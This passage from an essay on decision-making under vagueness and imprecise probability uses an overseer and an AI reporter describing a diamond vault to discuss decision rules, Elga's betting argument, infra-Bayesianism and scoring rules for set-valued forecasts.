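Evidence about the overseer can eliminate a reading, but inspecting the vault can't, because determinate evidence has the same probability on every reading. Suppose she adds, "I need to know whether we can still display it." If she wanted an intact gem all along, we can drop Reading A as a misinterpretation of her question, and the report for the first vault shrinks from {0.5, 0.8} to {0.5}.

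The reporter may be unsure what she meant. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for two meanings, the material and an intact gem, and her remark is four times as likely if she meant the gem. The probability that she meant the gem rises to 0.8, and the probability that her claim is true in the sense she intended is 0.8·0.5 + 0.2·0.8 = 0.56. The reporter can revise this figure as it gathers more evidence about what she meant.

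Past usage can also eliminate readings. If every earlier report about the vault recorded crushed stones as lost, Reading A may never have been admissible in this setting, in which case the original list of readings was wrong.

The overseer may also never have thought about powder, in which case she had no intention for the reporter to discover. Her remark about displaying the gem is then a reason for her to choose Reading B, but not evidence that she had already chosen it. If the reporter asks her and she picks Reading B, the report becomes {0.5} because she has decided what the word means. The earlier report of {0.5, 0.8} was correct for the question as she originally asked it.

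## Deciding with a set

An overseer whose report assigns "the diamond is in the vault" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 may have to act before anyone decides whether powder counts. Under expected utility theory, a person with one probability function should choose the act with the highest expected value, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Someone with two functions gets two expected values for each act, and the act that is best under one function may be poor under the other.

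### When the wording matters

Many decisions don't depend on the word "diamond". Suppose the overseer wants to know what the contents of the first vault are worth. An intact gem would sell for 100, powder would sell for 5, and an empty vault would bring in nothing. The expected price is 0.5·100 + 0.3·5 + 0.2·0 = 51.5. Neither reading of "diamond" changes what a buyer would pay, so she needs only the world distribution. If an overseer can say what each world is worth to her, she should use those values and ignore the set.

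The set matters when the payoffs depend on the vague word. A contract may promise payment if "the diamond is in the vault", or a safety rule may forbid plans that "harm" anyone. People's values can also depend on vague words. Williams supposes that Alpha, who is about to enter the Cabinet, cares only about what happens to himself. Alpha may know where every particle will end up and still have no answer to whether a benefit to Omega is a benefit to him. Williams therefore gives each reading its own utility function (a measure of how good each outcome is) and probability function.

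In the vault example, suppose the overseer has to decide whether to approve an AI system's plan for running the building overnight. If she approves it, a contract with the diamond's owner pays 10 if the diamond is in the vault in the morning and charges 12 if it isn't. She can hedge by taking a smaller contract, which pays 5 or charges 4. She can also delay the plan and collect a fee of 1 whether or not the diamond is there, or reject it and get nothing.

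| Act | Payoff if yes | Payoff if no | Expected value on Reading B (0.5) | Expected value on Reading A (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | −12 | −1 | 5.6 |
| Hedge | 5 | −4 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Delay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approving the plan is best on Reading A (the diamond's material), and delaying is best on Reading B (an intact gem). If the report had given only the midpoint, 0.65, the expected values would have been 2.3 for approving, 1.85 for hedging and 1 for delaying. The overseer would have approved the plan without knowing that she should expect a loss on one of the readings.

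### Five rules and four acts

Interval dominance rules out an act if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some other act. Rejecting is worth at most 0 and delaying is worth at least 1, so the rule excludes rejecting. The ranges for the other three acts overlap, so the rule permits all of them. A language model that gives a probability range for each possible answer can use the same rule to choose between answers.

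Maximality compares acts one function at a time. It rules out an act if a single alternative has a higher expected value on every function. In this example it permits the same three acts, but it can be stricter than interval dominance. Suppose an agent offers to arrange the approval for a charge of 0.5. Approving through the agent is worth −1.5 on Reading B and 5.1 on Reading A. Approving directly is better on both, so maximality rules out using the agent. Interval dominance doesn't, because it compares whole ranges rather than values on the same reading, and the range from −1.5 to 5.1 overlaps with the range from −1 to 5.6.

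E-admissibility, Isaac Levi's rule, permits an act only if it is best on at least one probability function in the set. The rule permits approving and delaying but excludes hedging, because approving beats hedging on Reading A and delaying beats it on Reading B, although no single act beats it on both. The two remaining acts are not tied. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a small improvement to one option breaks a tie but may leave two incomparable options incomparable. If the fee for delaying rose from 1 to 1.5, approving would still be better than delaying on Reading A and worse on Reading B.

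Γ-maximin (Γ, "gamma", stands for the set) selects the act with the highest minimum expected value. The minimums are −1 for approving, 0.5 for hedging, 1 for delaying and 0 for rejecting, so it selects delaying. Levi's preferred approach, as Williams describes it, is roughly to apply Γ-maximin to only the E-admissible acts, which again selects delaying.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, uses a number α between 0 and 1 that measures optimism. The value of an act is α times its highest expected value plus (1 − α) times its lowest. Approving is then worth 6.6α − 1, hedging 2.7α + 0.5 and delaying 1. Delaying is best if α is below about 0.19, hedging is best between about 0.19 and 0.38, and approving is best above that.

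| Rule | Acts it permits |
|---|---|
| Interval dominance | approve, hedge, delay |
| Maximality | approve, hedge, delay |
| E-admissibility | approve, delay |
| Γ-maximin | delay |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.3 | hedge |
| Midpoint | approve |

Hedging becomes E-admissible if the set includes the convex hull, which adds every weighted average of the two functions. At a probability of 0.6, hedging is worth 1.4, approving 1.2 and delaying 1. Hedging is best for every probability between 5/9 and 8/13, or roughly 0.56 to 0.62. If the spread came from ignorance about a sensor, 0.6 might be the right probability and hedging might be wise. But 0.6 isn't the probability of the claim on either reading of "diamond", so including the averages permits hedging even though it isn't the best act on either reading.

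Williams accepts that his theory forbids such compromises. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive or dead, and a doctor can provide an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If the doctor simply didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment could be a sensible way to limit the waste. In the indeterminate case, however, the theory rules it out because no reading recommends it. The expensive treatment is best on the reading where the patient is alive, and withholding treatment is best on the reading where the patient is dead.

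That is hard to accept as a general rule, since doctors and overseers often have good reasons to limit their losses. Some of those reasons concern facts that the example leaves out. For instance, an overseer may not know how a court would later interpret the contract, but this is uncertainty about a fact, and she can hedge against it in the ordinary way.

### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Some philosophers think the lack of an agreed rule is a reason not to use sets at all. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability that the next object is toothpaste, rather than a range such as 10% to 80%, even though the evidence doesn't seem to support any exact number.

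Let H be a claim with this range. Someone offers you two bets, one immediately after the other:

- Bet 1: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet 2: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know in advance that both offers are coming, your opinion about H won't change between them, and you care only about money. Taking both bets guarantees you a gain of $5. Elga's main premise is that refusing both would be irrational.

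A person with an exact probability p never refuses both bets. Bet 1 has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6, and Bet 2 has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4. Every p meets at least one of these conditions. If p instead ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of Bet 1 ranges from −5 to 12.5 and that of Bet 2 from −7.5 to 10. If you apply E-admissibility to each bet separately, you may refuse each one and so miss the $5 guaranteed by taking both.

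Elga then considers rules that forbid this. One is the midpoint rule, but it values a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste at exactly $45, and evidence too thin to support an exact probability seems too thin to support an exact price. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) adds that the rule is even worse than he had thought, because Sarah Moss had shown that it can lead to bets that no rational person with exact probabilities would make. To illustrate, suppose a patch of paint is borderline between three colours, and each reading of the vague colour words assigns it to exactly one of them. The probability of each colour ranges from 0 to 1, so the midpoint rule values a ticket on each colour at 0.5. The three tickets would cost 1.5 in total, although on every reading exactly one of them pays 1.

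Another proposal is that your range narrows when you act. If you refused Bet 1, you would drop the probability functions on which taking it was better, leaving a range of 0.6 to 0.8, so you would then take Bet 2. Elga objects that this changes your opinion without any new evidence. For example, putting on a rain poncho would make you confident of rain.

You might instead keep your opinion and plan to take Bet 2 after refusing Bet 1, or judge the sequence of choices irrational even though each one is permissible. Elga answers both suggestions with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. For Sally, Bet 2 has the same possible payoffs whether she has just refused Bet 1 or never heard of it. He concludes that rationality can't require her to take Bet 2 in one case and allow her to refuse it in the other.

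### Replies to Elga

The argument fails against Γ-maximin if you think ahead, as Elga concedes in his errata. Mahtani (2016) works through the calculation in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. If you have taken Bet 1, taking Bet 2 guarantees $5, while refusing it has a minimum expected value of −$5. If you have refused Bet 1, taking Bet 2 has a minimum expected value of −$7.50, while refusing it has a minimum of $0. So you know that your second choice will match your first. The first choice is then effectively between taking both bets, worth $5, and taking neither, worth $0, and Γ-maximin recommends taking both.

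Elga answers that Γ-maximin has other unattractive consequences, such as sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information. Mahtani points out that this answer requires finding a separate fault with every rule that allows the same calculation, including the Hurwicz rule. She offers a general objection. The calculation works only if you can predict your second choice, but she argues that people with imprecise probabilities have unstable betting behaviour. In her paper on the dispositional account of credence, she says that such a person may take or refuse a bet on the same evidence and terms without being irrational. Someone who may do either can't treat the first choice as a choice about both bets.

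Her objection is convincing against people who bet on a whim. It is weaker against an overseer with a written decision rule, or software that applies one, because anyone can work out in advance what the rule will recommend.

Other replies accept rules that permit refusing both bets. Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also argues that Elga has not established his conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that reasoning like Elga's would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

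In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015), Susanna Rinard replies by applying supervaluationism to the word "permissible". An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible under every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible under none; its permissibility is indeterminate otherwise. With a range of 0.1 to 0.8, it is indeterminate whether you may refuse Bet 1, and likewise for Bet 2. But under every function, at least one of the refusals is impermissible, so refusing both is determinately impermissible. Under Rinard's rule, Sally's refusal of Bet 2 also has the same status whether or not she has refused Bet 1, which answers Elga's complaint about treating identical choices differently. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, similarly argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credence is a case of vagueness.

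The rule gives less help to someone who has to act. In the vault example, hedging and rejecting are determinately impermissible under the rule, and it is indeterminate whether approving or delaying is permissible. The overseer still has to choose between approving and delaying.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Seamus Bradley's (2019) objection that Rinard's theory has difficulty accommodating some common preferences about the urn of 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite, so no single function in the set supports both.

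### How to settle a bet on a vague claim

Elga's bets have clear outcomes, since the next object from the bag either is toothpaste or isn't. Suppose H is instead "the diamond is in the vault", and the vault turns out to contain powder. If the same reading of H settles both bets, you gain $5 whichever reading is used. But if one referee counts the powder as the diamond for Bet 1 and another doesn't for Bet 2, you lose both bets, a total of $20. If the bets are void whenever the question has no settled answer, you lose nothing here by refusing them. So Elga's main premise applies to vague claims only if a rule settles both bets consistently.

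Philosophers' betting test for degrees of belief has the same gap. *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* describes Bruno de Finetti's version, in which you name a rate p before a bookmaker chooses a stake S. You pay p·S and receive S if the claim is true, but the bookmaker may make S negative, which reverses the payments. If you say 0.8 for a fair coin landing heads, he can charge you £8 for a ticket that pays £10 on heads. If you say 0.2, he can make you sell him that ticket for £2. You avoid a bad deal only by saying 0.5. But if the claim is "the diamond is in the vault" and the vault contains powder, nobody can say whether S is due.

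Adding terms for borderline cases solves this, but the price then depends on the terms. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if the diamond is in the first vault:

| What happens if the vault contains powder | Fair price |
|---|---|
| The ticket pays nothing | 0.5 |
| The ticket pays half | 0.65 |
| The buyer gets the price back | 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71 |
| The ticket pays in full | 0.8 |

Each row describes an ordinary bet on the contents of the vault, and all four prices come from the same world distribution. The same person might well pay 0.5 on the first set of terms and 0.65 on the second, so we can't infer a degree of belief in the vague claim from either price alone.

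This weakens a familiar argument that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. Suppose your prices for a claim and its negation add up to 0.7. A bookmaker can buy both tickets from you for 0.7 and collect 1 from whichever wins. But if tickets pay nothing in borderline cases, the fair prices for the first vault are 0.5 for the claim and 0.2 for its negation. Selling both doesn't guarantee a loss, because there is a 0.3 chance that neither will pay. These prices match the degrees of belief in Field's theory. If borderline tickets pay half, the fair prices are 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1. We can't use betting arguments to decide between Field's theory and its rivals without an independent reason to prefer one set of terms.

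An overseer with a real contract should find out how the other party or a court would settle a dispute. If an arbitrator would count powder as the diamond with probability q, the probability of payment is 0.5 + 0.3q. With q = 1/3 this is 0.6, and hedging is the best of the four acts. If the contract is void when the vault contains powder, approving is worth 0.5·10 − 0.2·12 = 2.6, hedging 1.7 and delaying 1, so she should approve the plan. The choice between readings remains open only if nobody else will rule on the wording, or if she must rule on it herself.

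### Choosing a reading

Alpha is in that position, because no referee will decide whether he is Omega. A broker offers him an investment that costs a small amount now and pays Omega a large sum later. If Alpha declines, he can spend the money on a last party. Williams assigns the outcomes these values:

| Act | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha isn't Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 |

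If the machine gave Alpha a 50% chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and rejecting would have one of −40, so he should invest. But his survival isn't a matter of chance. Williams adopts a rule that Brian Weatherson calls Caprice. Like E-admissibility, it permits any act that is best on some reading, so Alpha may either invest or reject.

Williams adds a further rule, Randomize, under which Alpha chooses at random, and the chance of each act equals the share of readings on which it is best. Choosing at random is different from choosing to toss a coin. Suppose the broker offers to decide by tossing a fair coin and adds a bonus worth 1. The toss is worth 56 if Alpha is Omega and −94 if he isn't, so investing is better than the toss on the first reading and rejecting is better on the second. Under Williams's theory, Alpha may not accept the toss but may choose at random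 with the same chances, which Williams finds "both intriguing and puzzling".

Randomize isn't a good rule for oversight. It needs weights for the readings, which are hard to justify, and two overseers with the same report could do opposite things without either being able to explain why. Caprice alone would let an overseer choose Reading B because she needs a gem she can display, and record that as her reason.

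Williams also applies his theory to speech. Suppose saying "that patch is red" is worth 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. There are 99 borderline patches, ordered from nearly clear red to nearly clear orange, and 100 equally weighted places to draw the line. If someone sees only the 91st patch, the chance that she calls it red is 9/100, because it is on the red side of only nine of the lines. If she has already called the first 90 patches red, only ten lines fit her earlier answers. Nine of those put the 91st patch on the red side, so the chance rises to 9/10. Under this model, a reporter limited to yes-or-no answers could give different answers about the same object depending on the order of the questions.

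### Sticking to the first choice

In that example, the speaker's earlier answers limit the later ones. Williams has a practical reason for this. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to refund half the money if Alpha cancels the investment. Cancelling is worth 5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't, so it is the best choice on the reading where he doesn't survive. But investing and then cancelling is worse on both readings than rejecting the investment at the start, which is worth 10 if he is Omega and −90 if he isn't.

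The overseer could make a similar mistake. Suppose she approves the plan because of Reading A, and the gem's owner then offers to release her from the contract for a payment of 0.5. On Reading B she should accept, since the contract has an expected value of −1. She would then lose 0.5 for certain, although she could have rejected the plan and lost nothing.

To avoid this, Williams keeps a record of the readings still in play and removes those on which the chosen act wasn't permissible. Once Alpha invests, the only reading left is the one on which he survives, so he keeps the investment. This resembles the narrowing rule that Elga rejected, but it is easier to defend for readings. Putting on a poncho is no evidence of rain, so it shouldn't change anyone's opinion about the weather. An overseer who acts on Reading A settles how she will use the word "diamond", much as a court sets a precedent,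 and doesn't have to change her opinion about the contents of the vault.

Elga found a difficulty with this theory too. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a bonus worth 1 to decide in five minutes instead of now. If Alpha expects to choose at random later, waiting is worth 56 or −94, like the coin toss, so on each reading he should decide immediately. Yet whichever act he then chooses, he would have been better off waiting, collecting the bonus and choosing the same act.

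Williams offers two main solutions. The first is to choose the best complete plan on each reading. On the reading where Alpha survives, waiting and then investing is worth 101, and on the other reading, waiting and then rejecting is worth −89, so both plans begin with waiting. On this view the record of readings is just bookkeeping, and Alpha's beliefs don't change. In the second solution, Alpha makes up his mind when he acts, and really comes to believe that he is Omega or that he isn't. Waiting is then evaluated on each reading by assuming that he will later do what is rational on that reading, and it is again the best choice on both. Williams is attracted to this second view but doesn't want his theory to depend on it. An overseer needs only the bookkeeping, since she can follow a definition consistently without believing that it was the right one all along.

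Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, objects to Williams's theory and denies that rationality includes any essentially diachronic norms, rules that tie what you should do now to what you did or believed at other times. If Moss is right, using Reading A yesterday doesn't in itself oblige the overseer to use it today. The overseer may still have reasons to use it today, such as a written definition that the gem's owner is relying on. Those reasons would disappear if both sides agreed on a new definition.

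The choice is more serious when the vague word expresses a moral value. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) evaluates three kinds of theory about how to decide when it is indeterminate what someone morally ought to do. Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* treats choices between conflicting values as decisions under indeterminacy. If a rule forbids an AI system to "harm" people, choosing between readings of "harm" is partly a moral decision, and an AI reporter shouldn't make it without saying so by choosing a decision rule.

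### Infra-Bayesianism and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI alignment research, combines credal sets with a worst-case rule. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020 in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. They wanted to solve a problem for AI systems that learn by updating probabilities. The usual guarantees for such systems assume that one of their hypotheses describes the environment exactly. But the real world is far more complicated than any system inside it, and it also contains the system, so every hypothesis may be at least slightly wrong.

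An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 without specifying the other digits. A convex set represents this hypothesis by including every probability distribution that fits it. The system then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value, as in Γ-maximin.

Unlike ordinary Γ-maximin, the theory updates by keeping track, for each function in the set, of how probable the evidence was under that function and what the system would have gained if the evidence had been different. This removes the reason to avoid looking at Roger White's painted coin before deciding whether to pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. Let x again be the unknown probability of X. Buying the ticket when "X" faces up contributes x/2 − 0.225 to the expected value of your policy,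 and buying it when "not X" faces up contributes (1 − x)/2 − 0.225, so the total is 0.05 for every x.

Ordinary Γ-maximin ignores the second part once you have seen "X". The probability of heads could then be 0, so under this rule you refuse the ticket. An infra-Bayesian system still counts both parts. Refusing after "X" but buying after "not X" could be worth as little as −0.225, if x is 1, so the system buys the ticket and has no reason to pay to avoid looking.

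The theory can also handle vague words formally, by treating the correct reading as one more unknown feature of the environment. Adding the averages doesn't change the worst case, because an average is never lower than the smallest number that goes into it. For the first vault, the worst-case rule recommends delaying whether or not we use the hull.

The interpretation of infra-Bayesianism fits indeterminate questions less well. Its worst-case rule protects a system against an environment that may turn out to be hostile, but no reading of "diamond" will turn out to have been the true one. Which reading is worst also depends on the act. If the vault contains powder, a bet that the diamond is there loses on Reading B and a bet that it isn't loses on Reading A, so the system evaluates each bet using a different meaning of the word. Infra-Bayesianism is therefore a theory of ignorance, and applying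 it to readings is a policy of caution that someone has to choose. That policy makes sense for a rule against harm if the people who wrote the rule want to prevent harm on every reasonable reading.

When a report contains both ignorance and indeterminacy, the overseer can handle them separately. Williams suggests in a note that a decision-maker could apply a preferred rule for ignorance within each reading and treat the result as the recommendation for that reading. In the earlier case with two accounts of how a sensor fails, the claim has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 on Reading A and 0.5 and 0.3 on Reading B. The worst-case values for approving, hedging and delaying are −1, 0.5 and 1 on Reading A, and −5.4, −1.3 and 1 on Reading B. Delaying has the highest worst-case value on both readings, so an overseer who is cautious about the sensor can delay without deciding what "diamond" means.

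## Scoring and training a reporter that gives sets

In the examples so far, the overseer has had correct probabilities for each reading. A real reporter would have to learn to produce them, and training it requires a score that rewards better reports. Good scores for single probabilities have existed for decades, but several theorems show that no ordinary score works for sets, at least when the set represents ignorance about a single outcome.

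### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of q loses (1 − q)² if the answer is yes and q² if it is no. Someone who believes that yes has probability p therefore expects to lose

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

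The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second term is zero only if q equals p, so the honest forecast has the lowest expected loss. If p is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect no other report to score better than their actual belief, and strictly proper if they expect every other report to score worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the plain distance between the report and the outcome isn't even proper. If the loss for reporting a probability q were 1 − q when the answer is yes and q when it is no, someone with a belief of 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.3 by reporting 1. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, explain that Bruno de Finetti valued strictly proper rules because experimenters can use them to get people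 to report their real degrees of belief.

The same arithmetic applies to training. A neural network learns by adjusting its outputs to lower its average loss on labelled examples. Suppose it can't tell a thousand of these examples apart, and 700 of them are labelled "yes". It must give them all the same output q, so its average Brier loss on them is the formula above with p = 0.7, and training pushes q towards 0.7. This doesn't require the network to have a motive to be honest. But the network learns how often the label is "yes", which is the right probability only if the labels are right.

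### What happens when a set gets a score

Suppose the reporter may answer a yes/no question with a range such as [0.5, 0.8]. Under any scoring rule, this report has a pair of losses, one if the answer is yes and another if it is no. A single probability q also has such a pair, which under squared error is (1 − q)² and q². For q = 0.65, the losses are about 0.12 and 0.42. As q goes from 0 to 1, these pairs trace a curve on which the square roots of the two losses, 1 − q and q, always add up to 1. A pair lies above the curve if its square roots add up to more than 1, and below it if they add up to less.

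| Way of scoring [0.5, 0.8] | Loss if yes | Loss if no | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss of the worse end | 0.25 | 0.64 | above the curve |
| Average loss of the two ends | 0.145 | 0.445 | above the curve |
| Brier loss of the midpoint | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | on the curve |
| Brier loss of the better end | 0.04 | 0.25 | below the curve |

If the pair lies above the curve, some single probability has a lower loss than the set whether the answer is yes or no. In the first two rows, 0.65 is one such probability, so nobody who wants a low loss should report the set.

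If the pair lies on the curve, the set ties with a single probability, and someone who believes the set has no reason to report it instead of that number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler point out that under the midpoint rule, the range [0, 1] always gets the same score as 0.5. An experimenter who used this rule couldn't expect people to reveal which of the two they believed. Ties are also a problem for a theory of rational belief. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, object that standard accuracy-based approaches make it rational to switch between precise and imprecise beliefs at will, without new evidence.

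If the pair lies below the curve, the rule gives people who hold exact beliefs a reason to report the set instead. Under the better-end rule, someone whose belief is exactly 0.65 expects to lose 0.65·0.04 + 0.35·0.25, or about 0.11, by reporting [0.5, 0.8], but about 0.23 by reporting 0.65. Reporting [0, 1] always gives the lowest possible loss, zero, because one of its ends matches the outcome.

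This temptation exists for every pair below the curve. A forecaster with an exact belief p compares reports by their expected loss, which is p times the loss if yes plus (1 − p) times the loss if no. The pairs with the same expected loss as the honest report lie on a straight line that touches the curve at that report. Because the curve bows towards zero loss, any pair below it is also below one of these lines, and a forecaster with the corresponding belief would expect a lower loss from reporting the set than from reporting honestly.

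### Three impossibility results

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a general version of this result in 2012. They showed that no scoring rule is strictly proper for forecasts that consist of a lower and an upper probability, if the scores are real numbers and change continuously with the forecast. They also assumed that a forecaster with a single probability function maximises expected utility.

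Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reach the same conclusion without the assumption about expected utility. They make six others:

- A belief state is a set of numbers between 0 and 1.
- Its inaccuracy is a single non-negative number.
- That number depends only on the belief state and on whether the claim is true.
- Similar ranges have similar inaccuracy.
- If one state is at least as accurate as another whatever the truth, and the second is rational from your point of view, so is the first.
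- A rational person finds only their own belief state rational.

The last assumption, which they call strict immodesty, corresponds to strict propriety. The six assumptions can't all be true. A range takes two numbers to describe and a loss takes only one, so a continuous rule can't give every range its own loss for the answer yes. Two different ranges must therefore have the same loss if the answer is yes. One of them does at least as well as the other if the answer is no, so it is at least as accurate in every case. Someone who believes the second range must then count the first range as rational too, which contradicts strict immodesty. For example, under the worse-end rule, [0.5, 0.8] and [0.5, 0.6] both lose 0.25 if the answer is yes, and the narrower range loses less if it is no.

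The result still holds if infinite losses are allowed. Allowing a few jumps in the score doesn't avoid it either, because the score would have to jump somewhere in every region of possible reports. The theorem also covers Dempster–Shafer belief functions, so replacing the set with Field's degrees of belief, which have that form, doesn't solve the problem.

One response is to weaken strict immodesty. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler propose that a rational person should find their own belief state rational but may also find others rational. They prove that, given a few further conditions on the score, every set must get the same score as some single probability within its range. They accept these ties because they think imprecision reflects the quality of someone's evidence, not the accuracy of their beliefs. A person who has tossed a coin many times and a person who has never seen it may have equally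 accurate opinions about the next toss.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, asks whether an interest in accuracy could require anyone to have a set of probabilities. Her example is a coin whose chance of landing heads is known only to be between 0.05 and 0.95. She measures accuracy from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, and makes three assumptions. The measure must agree with a plausible, continuous measure for single probabilities, it must have 0 and 1 as its limits, and no belief state that consists of probability functions may be dominated. (One state dominates another if it is never less accurate and sometimes more accurate.)

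Her proof starts by supposing that the set has accuracy r if the coin lands heads. By continuity, some single probability also has accuracy r if the coin lands heads. If the two differed in accuracy when the coin landed tails, one would dominate the other, which the third assumption forbids. So they are equally accurate however the coin lands, and someone who cares only about accuracy can't be required to choose the set.

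According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, James Joyce thinks a single number is the wrong way to measure the accuracy of a set. They reply that if imprecision rules out measuring accuracy with one number, then so does having exact opinions about several subjects, since a person may be accurate about the weather in Seattle and inaccurate about German geography. Schoenfield's second theorem allows accuracy to be any kind of object. It assumes that accuracy depends only on which attitudes a person has to true claims and which to false ones. A belief state that assigns the range from 0.05 to 0.95 to both heads and tails is therefore equally accurate however the coin lands, and so is one that assigns 0.5 to both. If either state were more accurate than the other when the coin landed heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin landed tails and would dominate, but neither is ever more accurate.

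This second tie is also a problem for people who think sets are merely permitted. Most philosophers think you must give heads a probability of 0.5 if you know the coin is fair. But accuracy alone can't explain that requirement if the range from 0.05 to 0.95 is never less accurate than 0.5.

These results depend on how one measures accuracy and what one takes accuracy to require. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* notes that some accuracy measures recommend imprecision when combined with certain decision rules. But a single loss for a single outcome won't make an honest set the one best report, and that lesson is fairly robust for someone training a reporter.

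### Scoring the bets that a set recommends

Some researchers still score sets but place weaker requirements on the score. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) treats a belief state as the collection of bets it recommends. The collection is in error when it includes a bet that loses or omits one that wins, and the score adds up the sizes of both kinds of error.

Take a simplified case with one yes/no question. A ticket pays 1 if the answer is yes, and its price may be anything from 0 to 1. The report [l, u] recommends buying the ticket below l, selling it above u and doing nothing in between. Suppose losing a given amount counts twice as much as missing a gain of the same size, and all prices count equally. After scaling, so that single probabilities keep their usual Brier scores, the losses are

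- if yes: [(1 − l)² + 2(1 − u)²]/3
- if no: [u² + 2l²]/3

The range from 1/3 to 2/3 then loses about 0.22 whatever the answer, while a forecast of 0.5 loses 0.25. The extra weight on losing bets makes caution worthwhile, so no single probability is certain to beat this range.

But the pair of losses lies below the curve, so a forecaster who believes exactly 0.5 gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the range from 1/3 to 2/3. The same report is best for a forecaster who believes the range from 0.2 to 0.8 and judges reports by their worst expected loss. The rule therefore makes it worthwhile to report a set, but the report doesn't reveal whether the forecaster believes a single probability or a range.

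Konek wants every coherent set to have some score under which no rival is certain to do better, while an incoherent set always has a rival that is certain to do better. He says that his paper makes only partial progress towards this, and he doesn't claim strict propriety. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) trace this work to a family of scores that Konek published in 2019, based on the Hurwicz rule, which weighs the best case against the worst. They argue that no score of this kind can be strictly proper for sets.

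The Delphi group used a similar penalty, called an interval score, for forecasts of quantities such as deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. The penalty was the width of the interval, plus a multiple of any distance by which the true number fell outside it, so that each unit of distance counted more than a unit of width. Suppose the multiplier is 10. An interval from 100 to 200 deaths gets a penalty of 100 if there are 150 deaths and 100 + 10·30 = 400 if there are 230. This works because the number of deaths can fall inside or outside the interval. A range of probabilities for one yes/no question can't be tested this way, because the outcome is only ever yes or no.

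### Scoring through a decision

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that we can evaluate a set only in relation to a decision and a model of where the data come from. In their approach, the user of a forecast chooses the act with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set, which is Γ-maximin stated in terms of losses. The forecaster's score is the loss from this act. The data may come from several distributions, as when a coin's bias changes from toss to toss or a population contains different groups. The overall result is the expected loss under the worst of these distributions.

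Suppose it rains on 50% of days at one weather station and on 80% at another, and the forecaster can't tell which station a question is about. The user of the forecast must name a number, which is scored by its Brier loss. If the user names 0.5, the expected loss is 0.25 at both stations. If the user names 0.65, it is about 0.27 at the first station and 0.18 at the second, so the worst case is higher. To minimize the worst case, a user who relies on the range from 0.5 to 0.8 will name 0.5. A user who relies on the single forecast 0.5 will name the same number. The two forecasts therefore always get the same score, so the rule, though proper, is not strictly proper.

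The range still matters if the forecaster doesn't know what the user will decide. Someone who loses money when it rains needs to know the 80%, and someone who loses money when it stays dry needs to know the 50%. Fröhlich and Williamson also conclude that imprecise forecasts may be necessary when the loss function isn't known in advance. An overseer is normally in this situation, because a reporter's answers may inform many decisions that nobody has thought of yet.

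They also found that the set forecast with the best score need not be calibrated, although good scores and calibration go together for single probabilities. They call a forecast calibrated if the uncertainty it expresses is appropriate. A developer would therefore have to check the calibration of sets separately.

### A strictly proper rule that uses chance

Singh and colleagues begin with another impossibility result. If a scoring rule must make honestly reporting a set at least as good as any other report, according to every probability function in the set, then it must give every report the same score.

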